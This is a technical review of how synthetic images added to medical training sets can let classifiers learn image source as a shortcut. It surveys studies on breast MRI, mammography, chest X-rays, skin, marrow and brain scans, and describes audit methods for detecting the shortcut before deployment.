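Two studies from Memorial University of Newfoundland used only real images but took the classes from different sources. In the more extreme one, *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) trained two networks to decide whether a slice of a breast scan contained a tumour. All the tumour slices came from Duke University, and all the negative ones came from fastMRI, a collection built mainly for research on image reconstruction. The origin of a slice therefore determined its class, as at α = 1. The test slices came from a third collection, MAMA-MIA.

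They then trained the same networks on a mixed set, in which both classes contained slices from both collections. The specificities below are derived from the other published figures, which are consistent with each other only if about half of the test slices contained a tumour.

| Training set | Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate origins | WaveViT-Small | 50.5% | 99.9% | 1% |
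| Separate origins | EfficientNet-B3 | 52.7% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Mixed | WaveViT-Small | 84.6% | 96.5% | 73% |
| Mixed | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.8% | 99.7% | 78% |

The networks' 50% accuracy came from labelling nearly every slice as a tumour, the third rule in the earlier table, rather than from guessing. According to Dadrast and Usefi, the most plausible reason is that the networks had learned to separate scans by origin, Duke or fastMRI, and the new scans resembled those from Duke.

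Overlap with the training collection may explain this for many of them. Dadrast and Usefi describe MAMA-MIA as an independent cohort from the I-SPY2 trial. *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, lists four source collections, and 291 of the 1,506 patients come from the Duke collection that supplied the training images. The share may be much higher in the test, because Dadrast and Usefi kept only scans that covered both breasts. MAMA-MIA has 465 of those, and the 291 Duke patients account for 63% of them. Dadrast and Usefi do not mention removing these patients.

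If they stayed in, the first half of the experiment tests broken combinations more directly, because training had left out healthy slices from Duke. The networks misclassified those slices. The failure would also have extended well beyond Duke. If each patient supplied about the same number of slices, WaveViT-Small can have classified no more than about 3% of the healthy slices from patients elsewhere correctly.

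The recovery after mixing would be less impressive, though. With 80% of Duke patients assigned to training, about 230 of the 291 would have appeared in both the training and test sets. In the worst case, if the networks classified every Duke slice correctly, their accuracy on the remaining patients would have been about 59% and 70%. The true figures are probably higher, but they can't be calculated from the published totals.

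There are other reasons to doubt that origin explains the whole failure. The fastMRI negatives were scans of women without cancer, while the healthy test slices came from women who had a tumour elsewhere in the breast. A network that had learned some wider sign of cancer in the tissue would also have called those slices positive. The negative class was also very narrow. Each fastMRI patient contributed slices 20 to 170, so the 6,040 negative training slices from that collection came from just 40 women.

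Mixing changed both of these things along with the origins. It added 2,416 healthy slices from Duke, which taught the networks to tell healthy slices from tumour slices within the same kind of patient, and it enlarged the training set by about a quarter. It did not make origin and class independent either:

| Mixed training set | Tumour | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Duke | 19,071 | 2,416 |
| fastMRI | 3,672 | 6,040 |

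Phi is still 0.53 here, and 89% of the Duke slices contain a tumour. The plan was to add slices from the second collection equal to 40% of those from the first, but fastMRI had too few tumours. The networks still improved greatly, which suggests that removing even part of an association can help considerably. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. This would be expected for scans resembling Duke's if the networks were still using the leftover association, but tumour slices also outnumbered the others in training, which could have had the same effect.

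Reversing the pairing, as Babu and colleagues did by going from α = 1 to α = 0, would have done much to settle whether the networks relied on a slice's origin. If they did, networks trained on fastMRI tumours and healthy Duke slices should have labelled nearly every test slice as healthy.

### Borrowed cancers in mammography

The second study is closer to what a developer with a rare class would do. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) started from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador in which fewer than 3% of exams were suspicious. The study kept all the normal exams from that programme and added abnormal cases from CMMD, a collection of digital mammograms from China, and CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms. All the test images came from Newfoundland and Labrador.

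| Abnormal cases added from | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| CMMD | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| Both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

Each addition made the classifier worse. All three drops from the baseline were statistically significant, although the test overstated the certainty by treating the four views in an exam as independent. It is unclear whether the second collection did further harm, because the confidence intervals of the three lower scores overlap almost entirely.

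The loss of sensitivity is consistent with a shortcut based on origin. The fall in AUROC is more serious, because a uniform shift towards "normal" would not have caused it.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues kept the same image encoder frozen and trained only a simple final layer to predict which collection each image came from. It separated the three collections almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.9998, even though all the images had been cropped and had their brightness scaled in the same way. Because the encoder was frozen, the information was already present in features it had learned from other mammograms.

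They conclude that the extra cases led the classifier to rely more on an image's origin and less on signs of disease, but one of their own results counts against this. They also tested the classifiers on mixed sets, in which the normal exams were local but some of the abnormal ones came from the added collections. A classifier that relied on origin should have scored well on these sets. If half of the abnormal test images came from outside, ranking by origin alone would give an AUROC of 0.75. The outside share was probably larger, since CMMD has 1,775 patients and the screening programme only 149 suspicious exams, and a larger share would raise that AUROC. The classifiers actually scored between 0.648 and 0.653.

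The classifiers could have used an image's origin, but they probably didn't rely on it much. The added cases may have hurt performance in some other way. Every training batch of 80 images contained 20 abnormal ones, and once the outside cases were added, most of those 20 presumably came from elsewhere, so the classifiers trained on fewer local abnormalities. The outside cases also differed from the local ones, because they were lesions confirmed by biopsy, many of them obvious, while the local label meant only that a screening exam looked suspicious.

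### From hospital origin to generation

Unlike tests with generators, studies with only real images contain genuine tumours, so a drop in performance cannot come from disease that a generator rendered poorly. The breast study is good evidence that a standard network will fail on new patients when each class comes from a different source, even though the tumours are there to be learned, and that adding the missing combinations of class and source helps.

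The size of the effect does not apply to synthetic images. Duke and fastMRI differ in scanners, patients, file formats and slice selection, and a network can use any of these differences. A generator trained on a hospital's own scans would leave fewer differences between real and synthetic images, because it copies many of that hospital's peculiarities. Neither study measures how easily a network can detect the artefacts of a developer's own generator.

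In the breast study, the new scans resembled the collection that had supplied the tumours, which led to many false alarms. After rare-class augmentation, the likely error is instead a missed disease, as in the mole example. The mammography study was set up this way and its classifiers did miss more cancers, but whether they relied on image origin is more doubtful there than in the other studies.

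## Evidence from ordinary augmentation studies

Babu and colleagues deliberately linked image source to class to test whether a network would use source as a shortcut. Most teams that generate medical images want a better classifier, so they add the images to the training data and measure performance on real patients. Their results still bear on how often the shortcut does harm, because the way they add the images determines the association between source and label.

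### Synthetic images in every class

In *Synthetically enhanced*, Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 72,053 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from California. For every real X-ray, they generated ten synthetic ones with the same age, sex, race and 14 diagnostic labels. Each diagnosis was therefore equally common among real and synthetic images (phi = 0). They compared a classifier trained on the real images alone with one trained on the real images and all the synthetic images.

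| Real test images | AUROC, real training images only | AUROC, with synthetic images added |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (56,448) | 0.782 | 0.804 |
| MIMIC, Massachusetts (243,324) | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| Emory, Georgia (270,384) | 0.739 | 0.756 |

The gains were small but appeared in all three collections. They were largest for findings with a prevalence below 5%, so synthetic images can help with rare findings even when a developer does not reserve the images for the rare class.

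Classifiers trained only on synthetic images matched the scores of those trained only on real images when given twice as many images for CheXpert and three times as many for the other two collections. These classifiers could not exploit differences between real and synthetic images because they were trained on only one kind, so the synthetic X-rays must have contained usable signs of disease.

Diffusion models have a guidance setting that controls how strongly an image expresses the requested label. Khosravi and colleagues found that their results depended on this setting. They made three synthetic copies of the training set, each at a different setting, then trained a classifier on each copy and tested it on real images and on synthetic images made at the same setting.

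| Guidance setting | AUROC on real images | AUROC on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.797 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.741 | 0.967 |
| 7.5 | 0.698 | 0.984 |

Strong guidance exaggerates the signs of disease, and a classifier that has learned the exaggerated signs misses the subtler ones in real patients. Every training image here was synthetic, so source (real or synthetic) was not associated with class. A generator can therefore attach a misleading cue to a diagnosis even without such an association. A high score on synthetic test images is also no evidence of how well a classifier will do on real ones.

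Another of their experiments accidentally created a weak association between an image being synthetic and showing fluid around the lungs. The team added synthetic versions of the CheXpert images to 184,587 real X-rays from MIMIC. Fluid was present in 46% of the CheXpert images but about 24% of those from MIMIC. Phi was about 0.2, the same as at α = 0.6, compared with 0.90 in the mole example. The AUROC still rose slightly, from 0.790 to 0.796 on new MIMIC images and from 0.784 to 0.791 on Emory's. An association of this strength did not visibly harm the ranking of patients, though a uniform shift towards "no fluid" in real images would not change the AUROC.

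The same experiment exposed a flaw in how some studies measure gains. The AUROC rose by 0.043 on new CheXpert patients, but by 0.070 on CheXpert images that the generator had trained on. The synthetic images evidently carried information about particular training images, so testing on those images inflates the measured gain. Khosravi and colleagues raise this concern about several earlier studies, including a 2018 paper by Frid-Adar and colleagues on liver lesions, which was one of the first to report that GAN images improved a medical classifier.

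Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Medical Image Classifiers with Synthetic Data from Latent Diffusion Models*, found that the benefit of adding synthetic images depends on how many real images a developer already has. Their classifiers identified which of nine skin diseases a photograph showed. The team added ten synthetic photographs for every real one, in all nine classes, and tested on 360 real photographs. With 32 real images per disease, accuracy rose by up to 13.2 percentage points. With 228 per disease, accuracy fell by as much as 2.2 points or rose by as much as 2.0, depending on how they generated the images, and none of these changes was significant.

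The large gains started from a low base. With 32 real images per disease and one kind of synthetic image, the classifiers reached 29.4% accuracy, about the same as the 26.3% they reached with 64 real images and no synthetic ones. Guessing would give 11%. Sagers and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate benign from malignant skin conditions, again with ten synthetic images per real one in both classes. The best gains were between 7 and 12 points in each of three groups of skin types. But each group had only 32 test images, and labelling every image benign would be right for 74% of the collection, about as often as the classifiers trained without synthetic images were.

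### Replacing real bone marrow images

In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) replaced real training images with GAN images instead of adding to them. They had one microscope image each from 1,251 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), 51 with a rare form of it called acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), and 236 stem cell donors. They increased the share of GAN images in steps of 10%, at the same rate in every group, and tested each classifier on images from real patients.

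| Task | AUROC, all real | AUROC, all synthetic | Accuracy, all real | Accuracy, all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML or donor | 0.996 | 0.967 | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| APL or donor | 0.994 | 0.994 | 97.2% | 91.3% |
| AML or APL | 0.992 | 0.965 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Source and class were independent at every step, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when a developer generates only APL images. They suggest that the synthetic images contained enough features of each disease for a classifier to learn from. Classifiers trained only on real images also assigned 94% to 97% of the synthetic ones to the intended group. In the second row, accuracy fell by six points while the AUROC stayed the same. The classifier still ranked patients as well as before, but its threshold no longer suited real images. This mismatch can therefore occur without any association between source and class.

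The generator appears to have trained on all the patients, including those in the test sets. If so, the scores from training with synthetic images are probably somewhat too high, for the reason Khosravi and colleagues found.

In a separate test, Eckardt and colleagues kept all the real images and added synthetic ones. Accuracy rose from 94.2% to 97.1% for APL against donors and from 97.7% to 99.0% for AML against APL, but it did not improve consistently for AML against donors. The first gain is about eight of 287 patients. The team also used rotations, colour changes and similar transformations to even out the classes, so the strength of the association between source and class in this test is hard to determine.

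Eight haematologists judged whether images were real or synthetic and were right 63% of the time. One did much better than the others by noticing a fabric-like texture in the cell nuclei, especially in myeloblasts, the immature cells that multiply in acute myeloid leukaemia. The synthetic donor images lacked megakaryocytes, large cells that are sparse in real marrow. A network could in principle use the texture to recognise synthetic leukaemia images and the missing megakaryocytes to recognise synthetic donor images, even though both groups had the same share of synthetic images.

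### A generator for each tumour type

The problem is clearer in a brain scan study, *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (Noriega Cedeño, 2026). Noriega Cedeño used BRISC, a public set of scans showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. He trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of the four classes and three viewing planes, and added one or two synthetic images per real one. The ratio was the same for every class, but each GAN produced images of only one class.

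A rule that recognised only the generator would therefore classify every synthetic image correctly. Assigning every real image to the most common class would be right for 30% of them. A rule that did both would be right for 65% of the training set with one synthetic image per real one, and for 77% with two.

The study trained three kinds of classifier on 4,896 real images and tested them on 1,000 others, with ten runs for each condition. It also trained four augmented versions of each classifier, using synthetic images both unfiltered and after a filter had removed those least like real images.

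| Classifier | Real images only | Four versions with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on features from a fixed network | 80.7% | 79.6% to 80.3% |
| Small convolutional network | 93.9% | 94.7% to 95.0% |
| MobileViTV2, a pretrained network | 94.2% | 94.7% to 95.0% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only MobileViTV2 had a significant gain in accuracy, in three of its four versions. The paper reports its largest gain as 1.02 points, but the published averages differ by only 0.80.

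MobileViTV2 probably learned something about tumours from the synthetic images, or at least overfitted less, because it should not have improved on real images if it had only learned to sort the synthetic ones by generator. Still, one point is a modest improvement when the training set has doubled or tripled. Generator fingerprints could explain why so many of the synthetic images added little, but so could their lack of variety. The best of the twelve GANs covered less than 9% of the range of its real images.

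Noriega Cedeño also tested whether a model could tell the real images from the synthetic ones. He gave GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, 1,008 of each and asked it for the tumour type, the viewing plane and whether the image was real or synthetic. He scored the real-or-synthetic answers only for the 899 images whose tumour type and plane it had identified correctly. It was right for 519 of them (57.7%), modestly better than guessing.

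Noriega Cedeño acknowledges that this does not rule out artefacts that a classifier could use. For example, Shahriyar and colleagues' trained probe detected most of the synthetic X-rays that ratings of visible quality had missed. The real and synthetic brain scans had also gone through the same masking, resizing and brightness adjustment, which would have removed many processing marks but not necessarily the traces of generation.

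### Synthetic images only in the rare class

Sagers and colleagues designed a test that closely resembles the mole example. They took 200 photographs of each of the nine skin diseases, then cut the number for one disease to 25, 50 or 100. They added 7, 3 or 1 synthetic photographs per real one, respectively, to bring that disease back to 200. The other eight diseases had only real photographs, 1,600 in total.

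The table below gives the starting odds for an ideal learner that sees a real photograph. If the learner could not detect the photograph's source, the odds of the rare disease against the other eight would be 200 to 1,600, or 1 to 8.

| Real images of the rare disease | Synthetic images added | Odds if the learner detects the source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 175 | 1 to 64 |
| 50 | 150 | 1 to 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 to 16 |

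The control used duplicates of real photographs of the rare disease instead of generated images. Duplicates balance the classes without giving the classifier generation artefacts to detect. If a classifier trained with synthetic images did better than one trained with duplicates, the synthetic images would have added something beyond balance. If it did worse, possible reasons would include the shortcut and unrealistic images.

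The paper reports the outcome only in a supplementary figure. Its main reported gain, 13.2 points, comes from the experiment with synthetic images in all nine classes, so it is not evidence that rare-class augmentation works. Sagers and colleagues warn that performance could differ between patient groups if developers use real and synthetic images unequally across them.

Synthetic augmentation can give mixed results when some classes are very small. *A Critical Assessment of Generative Models for Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Schaudt, Späte and colleagues, 2023) tested five generators with five classifiers on 1,082 chest X-rays, of which 673 came from healthy patients and only 74 showed viral pneumonia other than COVID-19. Precision and recall improved substantially for individual classes, even compared with repeating the rarer images. The team attributes these gains to better class balance.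 Overall accuracy did not improve for most combinations. The GAN produced the most realistic images, but better image quality tended to go with smaller gains in classification. The generators have since been superseded, and only about 15 of the viral pneumonia images were available for testing.

### Rare breeds of cat

The clearest figures for rare-class augmentation come from Gupta and Brown (2026), who used photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*. They cut three cat breeds to 20 training images each and five to 50, and left the other 29 breeds with about 155 each. They then added 500 images, made in one of four ways, to each rare breed and tested on about 40 real photographs per breed. The figures are averages over three training runs.

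| Added to each rare breed | Accuracy, rare breeds | Accuracy, other breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.0% | 93.8% |
| 500 transformed copies of real images | 79.1% | 93.9% |
| 500 images from FastGAN | 77.8% | 93.3% |
| 500 images from Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 93.8% |
| 250 from each generator | 80.7% | 93.7% |

The loss with FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the gain with Stable Diffusion was not (p = 0.40). The three runs varied the classifier's training but apparently not the generators', so the FastGAN p-value is weak evidence of whether another set of FastGAN images would cause the same loss. In one run, accuracy on the Birman breed fell from 47.5% to 30.0% (from 19 correctly classified cats to 12), which alone lowered the average for the eight rare breeds by about two percentage points.

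Gupta and Brown blame mode collapse. They passed the images through the classifier trained only on real photographs and compared the extracted features. For the breeds with 20 real images, the FastGAN images formed two or three tight clusters away from the real ones. The average distance from a FastGAN image to the nearest real image was 14.7, compared with 8.9 for Stable Diffusion. In their view, the classifier trained with FastGAN images learned a few odd-looking versions of each breed that did not help it recognise real cats.

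The same clusters would also make a good shortcut. Images that lie far from every real photograph are easy to identify as synthetic, and here every synthetic image belonged to a rare breed. A network could therefore learn to label images in the clusters as rare breeds and most real photographs as common ones. One would expect the same feature comparison under either explanation, and Gupta and Brown did not test for the shortcut.

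Rare-breed accuracy also fell with ordinary transformations, which add no generation artefacts. This would favour mode collapse or overfitting as the explanation, but the transformed copies may have introduced a shortcut of their own. The team made them by flipping, rotating, recolouring and blurring photographs of the rare breeds only. Training applied flips and colour changes to every breed, but not rotation or blur, so those two could have marked an image as a rare breed in much the same way as a generation artefact. Plain duplicates, like those that Sagers and colleagues used, would have avoided this. The fall in rare-breed accuracy also varied more between runs, and the accompanying drop in the overall score was not significant (p = 0.07).

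Even with FastGAN, the classifier recognised 77.8% of real cats of rare breeds, so any contribution from the shortcut was far from dominant. A classifier that relied only on an image's source would have misclassified nearly all of these cats, as the networks of Babu and colleagues did with broken combinations. The breeds may have been unusually easy to learn, because the network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of cats and dogs. A classifier might rely more on the source when the signs of a disease are subtle.

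### Generated images against another shortcut

Developers also generate images to weaken an association that already exists in their real data. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, drew biased training sets from CheXpert in which sex predicted pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. At a bias of 0.95, for example, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had an effusion. The team then generated one synthetic X-ray for every real one, with the proportions reversed:

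| | Healthy | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Men, real | 95% | 5% |
| Men, synthetic | 5% | 95% |
| Women, real | 5% | 95% |
| Women, synthetic | 95% | 5% |

Over the whole set, neither sex nor source alone predicted effusion, but together they predicted it for 95% of the images. As in the scanner example, a classifier that used both would therefore keep the original bias on real patients.

The team compared six ways of generating the images. Some altered a real X-ray and others created a new one. These are the results on real, unbiased test images when all the training labels were available:

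| Bias | AUROC without synthetic images | AUROC with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (none) | 0.914 | 0.910 to 0.920 |
| 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.872 to 0.880 |
| 0.9 | 0.851 | 0.835 to 0.867 |
| 0.95 | 0.818 | 0.822 to 0.843 |

Synthetic images usually helped, although at a bias of 0.9 some methods made the classifier slightly worse. The average AUROC across all settings, including those with most labels missing, rose from 0.789 to between 0.798 and 0.823. With one label in ten available, the AUROC on X-rays from MIMIC also rose, from 0.873 to at least 0.890. So a strong association between the class and the combination of sex and source did not cancel the benefit.

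But a shortcut based on image source may have limited the benefit of the synthetic images. At a bias of 0.95, the best method recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to the bias. When sex predicted effusion perfectly, the AUROC was 0.503 without synthetic images and at most 0.518 with newly created ones. A classifier that relied on sex and source together would do this badly on real patients. So would one trained on poor synthetic images, and here the generators' training data included no men with effusions and no healthy women. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether the classifiers could detect the source, so their results cannot separate the two causes.

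### Reading the gains and losses

A gain on real patients limits how much a classifier can be relying on whether an image is real or synthetic. A classifier that used only this cue would give every real patient the same score, so it could not have produced the gains in these studies. The shortcut therefore does not always dominate when developers mix real and synthetic images.

These gains are less reassuring for rare-class augmentation, because the best medical evidence comes from Khosravi and colleagues, whose main experiment left no association for a classifier to exploit. The study of pets had a strong association, and one generator did harm while the other made no clear difference. This evidence is too limited to estimate how often the shortcut harms medical classifiers. Published results may also be too favourable. Gupta and Brown believed they were the first to report that GAN augmentation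 can do harm, which suggests teams seldom publish such losses.

The cause of a loss in accuracy is hard to identify because most of these teams tested only on real images. Khosravi and colleagues and Eckardt and colleagues tested some classifiers on synthetic images, but those classifiers had not trained on a mix of real and synthetic images. Comparing accuracy on real and synthetic images of a rare breed would not be enough to identify the cause either. Repetitive or exaggerated images are easy to classify, so accuracy would probably be higher on the synthetic ones even if the network ignored their source.

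Synthetic images of the common breeds would be more informative, because Gupta and Brown's networks never saw any in training. A network that had learned to treat "synthetic" as "rare" would assign many of them to rare breeds, whereas one that had only learned from repetitive pictures of rare cats would be much less likely to.

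## Finding the shortcut before deployment

An audit has to establish three things: that an image's source predicts its class in the training set, that a network can identify the source from the pixels, and that the trained classifier relies on the artefact for its predictions. The first two make a shortcut possible, but it exists only if the third is also true.

How easily a network can detect an attribute in an image often doesn't match how strongly that attribute is associated with the diagnosis. In the skin images that Drenkow and colleagues audited, networks could detect skin colour moderately well, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but skin colour carried no information about malignancy. Age carried more information about malignancy than any other patient attribute but was hard to detect, at 0.11. A cue that scores high on both measures could help a classifier, but Drenkow and colleagues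 treat such a finding only as a hypothesis that the classifier uses the cue.

### Why the usual test set hides the fault

If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the mole pool for testing, the test set will hold about 200 real benign images, 20 real melanomas and 180 synthetic ones. A source-only rule, which is useless on real patients, has an accuracy of 95% on this set, a sensitivity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.95.

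Cross-validation does not help find the shortcut. It divides the images into parts, called folds, and tests each fold with a model trained on the others. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues point out in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) that a bias in how the images were acquired is spread evenly over the folds, so it raises every score alike.

A developer could score the 20 real melanomas separately, but 20 is too few for a precise estimate. If the classifier recognised 58% of them, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 22 percentage points either way.

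### Counting the images

The easiest check is a provenance table with one row for each training image. Each row records the image's class, source, original file format and every processing step, along with subgroups such as sex, hospital and scanner. Rows for synthetic images also record the generator and its version, the collection it was trained on, the prompt, the settings and the random seed.

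The developer then counts the images in each combination of class, generator and subgroup. These counts can reveal a rare class made up mostly of synthetic images, a separate generator for each class, or an association that appears only when source and scanner are considered together. The check doesn't require a neural network, but it is limited to recorded information, so it can't cover the seeds and prompts for the Cheff X-rays, which are lost.

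An audit needs more than a balanced table, because one generator can leave different artefacts in different classes, as RoentGen did, and counting images would not detect this.

### Training a source classifier

The developer can test whether the source is detectable by training a network to tell real images from synthetic ones, after cropping, resizing and compressing both in the same way. The network should compare images within one class at a time, as in the method of Drenkow and colleagues, so that the disease doesn't reveal the source. In the mole pool, this means using only the malignant images.

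With so few real melanomas, the developer should use all of them. Drenkow and colleagues do this with cross-validation, pooling the predictions from all the folds. All images of one patient should go into the same fold, or the network may score well by recognising patients.

Identical processing can leave traces of how images originally differed. Drenkow and colleagues resized and cropped all their skin images to one format, but networks could still recover each image's original height, scoring 0.89 on the same scale.

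If the source classifier succeeds, the cue is available to the diagnostic network. A failure is less conclusive, because the classifier might have succeeded with a larger network or more images. The source classifier should therefore be at least as powerful as the diagnostic network, but even then, a failure based on 100 real melanomas cannot rule out a faint artefact.

### The four-cell test

The four-cell test measures the diagnostic classifier's accuracy separately on real benign, real malignant, synthetic benign and synthetic malignant images. The real images should come from patients whose images were not used to train the classifier or the generator, and the synthetic images should be new. The developer also has to generate synthetic benign moles, which the training set lacked, ideally with the same generator that made the melanomas. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy between the two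 synthetic cells could be due to the different generators.

The size of the cells limits what the test can show. If a classifier labels a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Images per cell | Interval around an accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

These intervals assume one image per patient. Several images of the same mole add less information than the same number of different moles.

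When the classifier fails almost completely on both broken combinations, as in the heart ultrasound experiment, the result is easy to interpret, but partial failures are harder. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, warn that a difference in accuracy between images with and without a suspected cue may not be due to the cue, because the two groups can differ in other ways. For example, synthetic melanomas may be exaggerated and therefore easy to classify, and synthetic benign moles may look strange.

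A control network helps to separate these explanations. The developer trains it on the same real images, with duplicates of the real melanomas in place of the synthetic ones, and tests it on the same four cells. Because the control is trained without synthetic images, it cannot have learned to associate them with malignancy. If synthetic benign moles look strange enough to be mistaken for melanomas, the control will misclassify them too.

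### Changing the source and keeping the anatomy

A paired test comes closer to showing cause and effect. The developer takes an image $x_i$, makes a copy $x_i'$ that differs only in the suspected cue, and records the change in the predicted probability of disease:

$$\Delta_i = p(x_i') - p(x_i).$$

Both versions show the same patient, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. The test also does not require a diagnosis for the image.

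Weng and colleagues tested the idea on visible cues in real images. They used a diffusion model to add or remove pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays, and rulers in skin photographs. For each cue, they trained three classifiers, varying the share of diseased training images that contained it.

| Cue and diagnosis | Diseased training images with the cue | AUROC, same association in test | AUROC, balanced test | Average size of change in probability |
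|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The changes in the predictions grew as the association strengthened, as expected if the classifiers relied on the cue. They did not fall to zero with balanced training sets, because editing an image alters the prediction somewhat whatever the classifier has learned.

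The direction of the change is more informative than its size. For the classifier with the strongest pacemaker association, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the balanced classifier, individual changes of 0.12 largely cancelled out, leaving both averages within 0.02 of zero. A developer should therefore report the signed average and compare it with the control network's.

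Weng and colleagues edit only a small part of the image, which works for a pacemaker but not for a generation artefact that covers the whole image. For a diffusion model that works on compressed images, the developer can instead pass a real image through the model's encoder and decoder without running diffusion. The reconstruction shows the same patient but contains the decoder's artefacts. If the synthetic training images were mostly malignant, a classifier that relies on those artefacts should give a reconstructed image of a mole a higher probability of malignancy than the original.

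If the classifier's output does not change, it may still rely on a shortcut, because the reconstruction lacks traces of the diffusion process itself. Many GANs have no encoder with which to reconstruct a real image. For those, the developer can impose one suspected feature at a time on a real image, for example by filtering out fine noise.

### When reconstruction erases the lesion

The decoder can also alter the anatomy. Müller-Franzes and colleagues found that reconstruction changed small veins in eye photographs, and it might also remove a small lesion. Removing a lesion from a diseased image would lower the predicted probability of disease, while the decoder's traces would raise it. The two effects could cancel, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use the source.

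Healthy images avoid most of this problem because they contain no lesion that reconstruction could remove. If the classifier labels a benign mole as malignant after reconstruction, the likely cause is either the traces or a false sign of disease that the decoder introduced. The control network can help distinguish the two, because it should respond to a false sign of disease but should not have learned to associate the traces with melanoma.

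This works when the synthetic images are mostly diseased. If they are mostly healthy, the classifier's output for a reconstructed diseased image could shift towards "healthy" either because of a shortcut or because the reconstruction lost the lesion. The developer could then paste the original lesion back into the reconstructed background, though the join might itself change the classifier's output. Pasting the lesion back into the unreconstructed image in the same way would show how much effect the join has.

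### Filtering, compressing and shuffling

The developer can also remove a suspected artefact and see whether the predictions change. They might compress all the test images, or shrink them and enlarge them again, and then repeat the four-cell test. If the classifier stops calling synthetic benign moles malignant but still recognises real melanomas, it was probably using something that the processing removed.

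A general fall in accuracy is ambiguous, because compression can remove signs of disease as well as artefacts, and a network may perform poorly on images processed in any way that was absent from its training data. Shahriyar and colleagues' probe flagged most real X-rays as synthetic after they were compressed. Retraining the classifier on images processed in the same way makes the processing familiar, but the developer is then testing a different classifier.

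Ong Ly and colleagues took removal to an extreme. They shuffled all the pixels in each image at random, which destroys every shape and texture and keeps only the histogram of brightness values. A network trained and tested on such images should score an AUROC of about 0.5 if histograms say nothing about the diagnosis. Any excess over 0.5 is their measure of shortcut learning, and they subtract it from the ordinary score to predict performance elsewhere:

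$$\text{estimate} = \text{ordinary AUROC} - \text{shuffled AUROC} + 0.5.$$

They applied this to 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including heart tracings, lung sounds and hospital notes as well as images. Four of the comparisons show the range of results:

| Training data | Ordinary AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimate | AUROC on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
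| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the ordinary score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate clearly failed on the heart tracings, where it was 0.18 below the true score.

The method assumes that histograms contain no reliable sign of disease. This may not hold for X-rays, where fluid in the chest makes part of the image whiter. But networks trained on shuffled data scored only 0.52 on average on shuffled data from other sources, so what they learned from the histograms seldom carried over.

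For synthetic images, a developer could run the shuffled test twice, once on the real images alone and once on the augmented pool. A much higher score on the pool would suggest that brightness, contrast or bit depth reveals an image's source. A low score would not rule out a shortcut, because shuffling destroys grid patterns and most other traces in the frequency spectrum, so the test would miss them.

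### Probes and heat maps

A linear probe fitted to the diagnostic network's features can show whether the network has kept information about an image's source. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) used such probes on networks that link chest X-rays to text, and recovered labels that reflected how the Open-I files were organised. They claim only that this information was recoverable, not that the networks had identified hospitals.

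Boland and colleagues instead attach probes to several layers, train each one to predict the diagnosis, and measure how far its outputs lie from 0.5. This shows how early in the network the diagnosis becomes clear. Unusual confidence in the early layers would be consistent with a classifier that uses an easy cue, but it could also occur when the diagnosis itself is easy.

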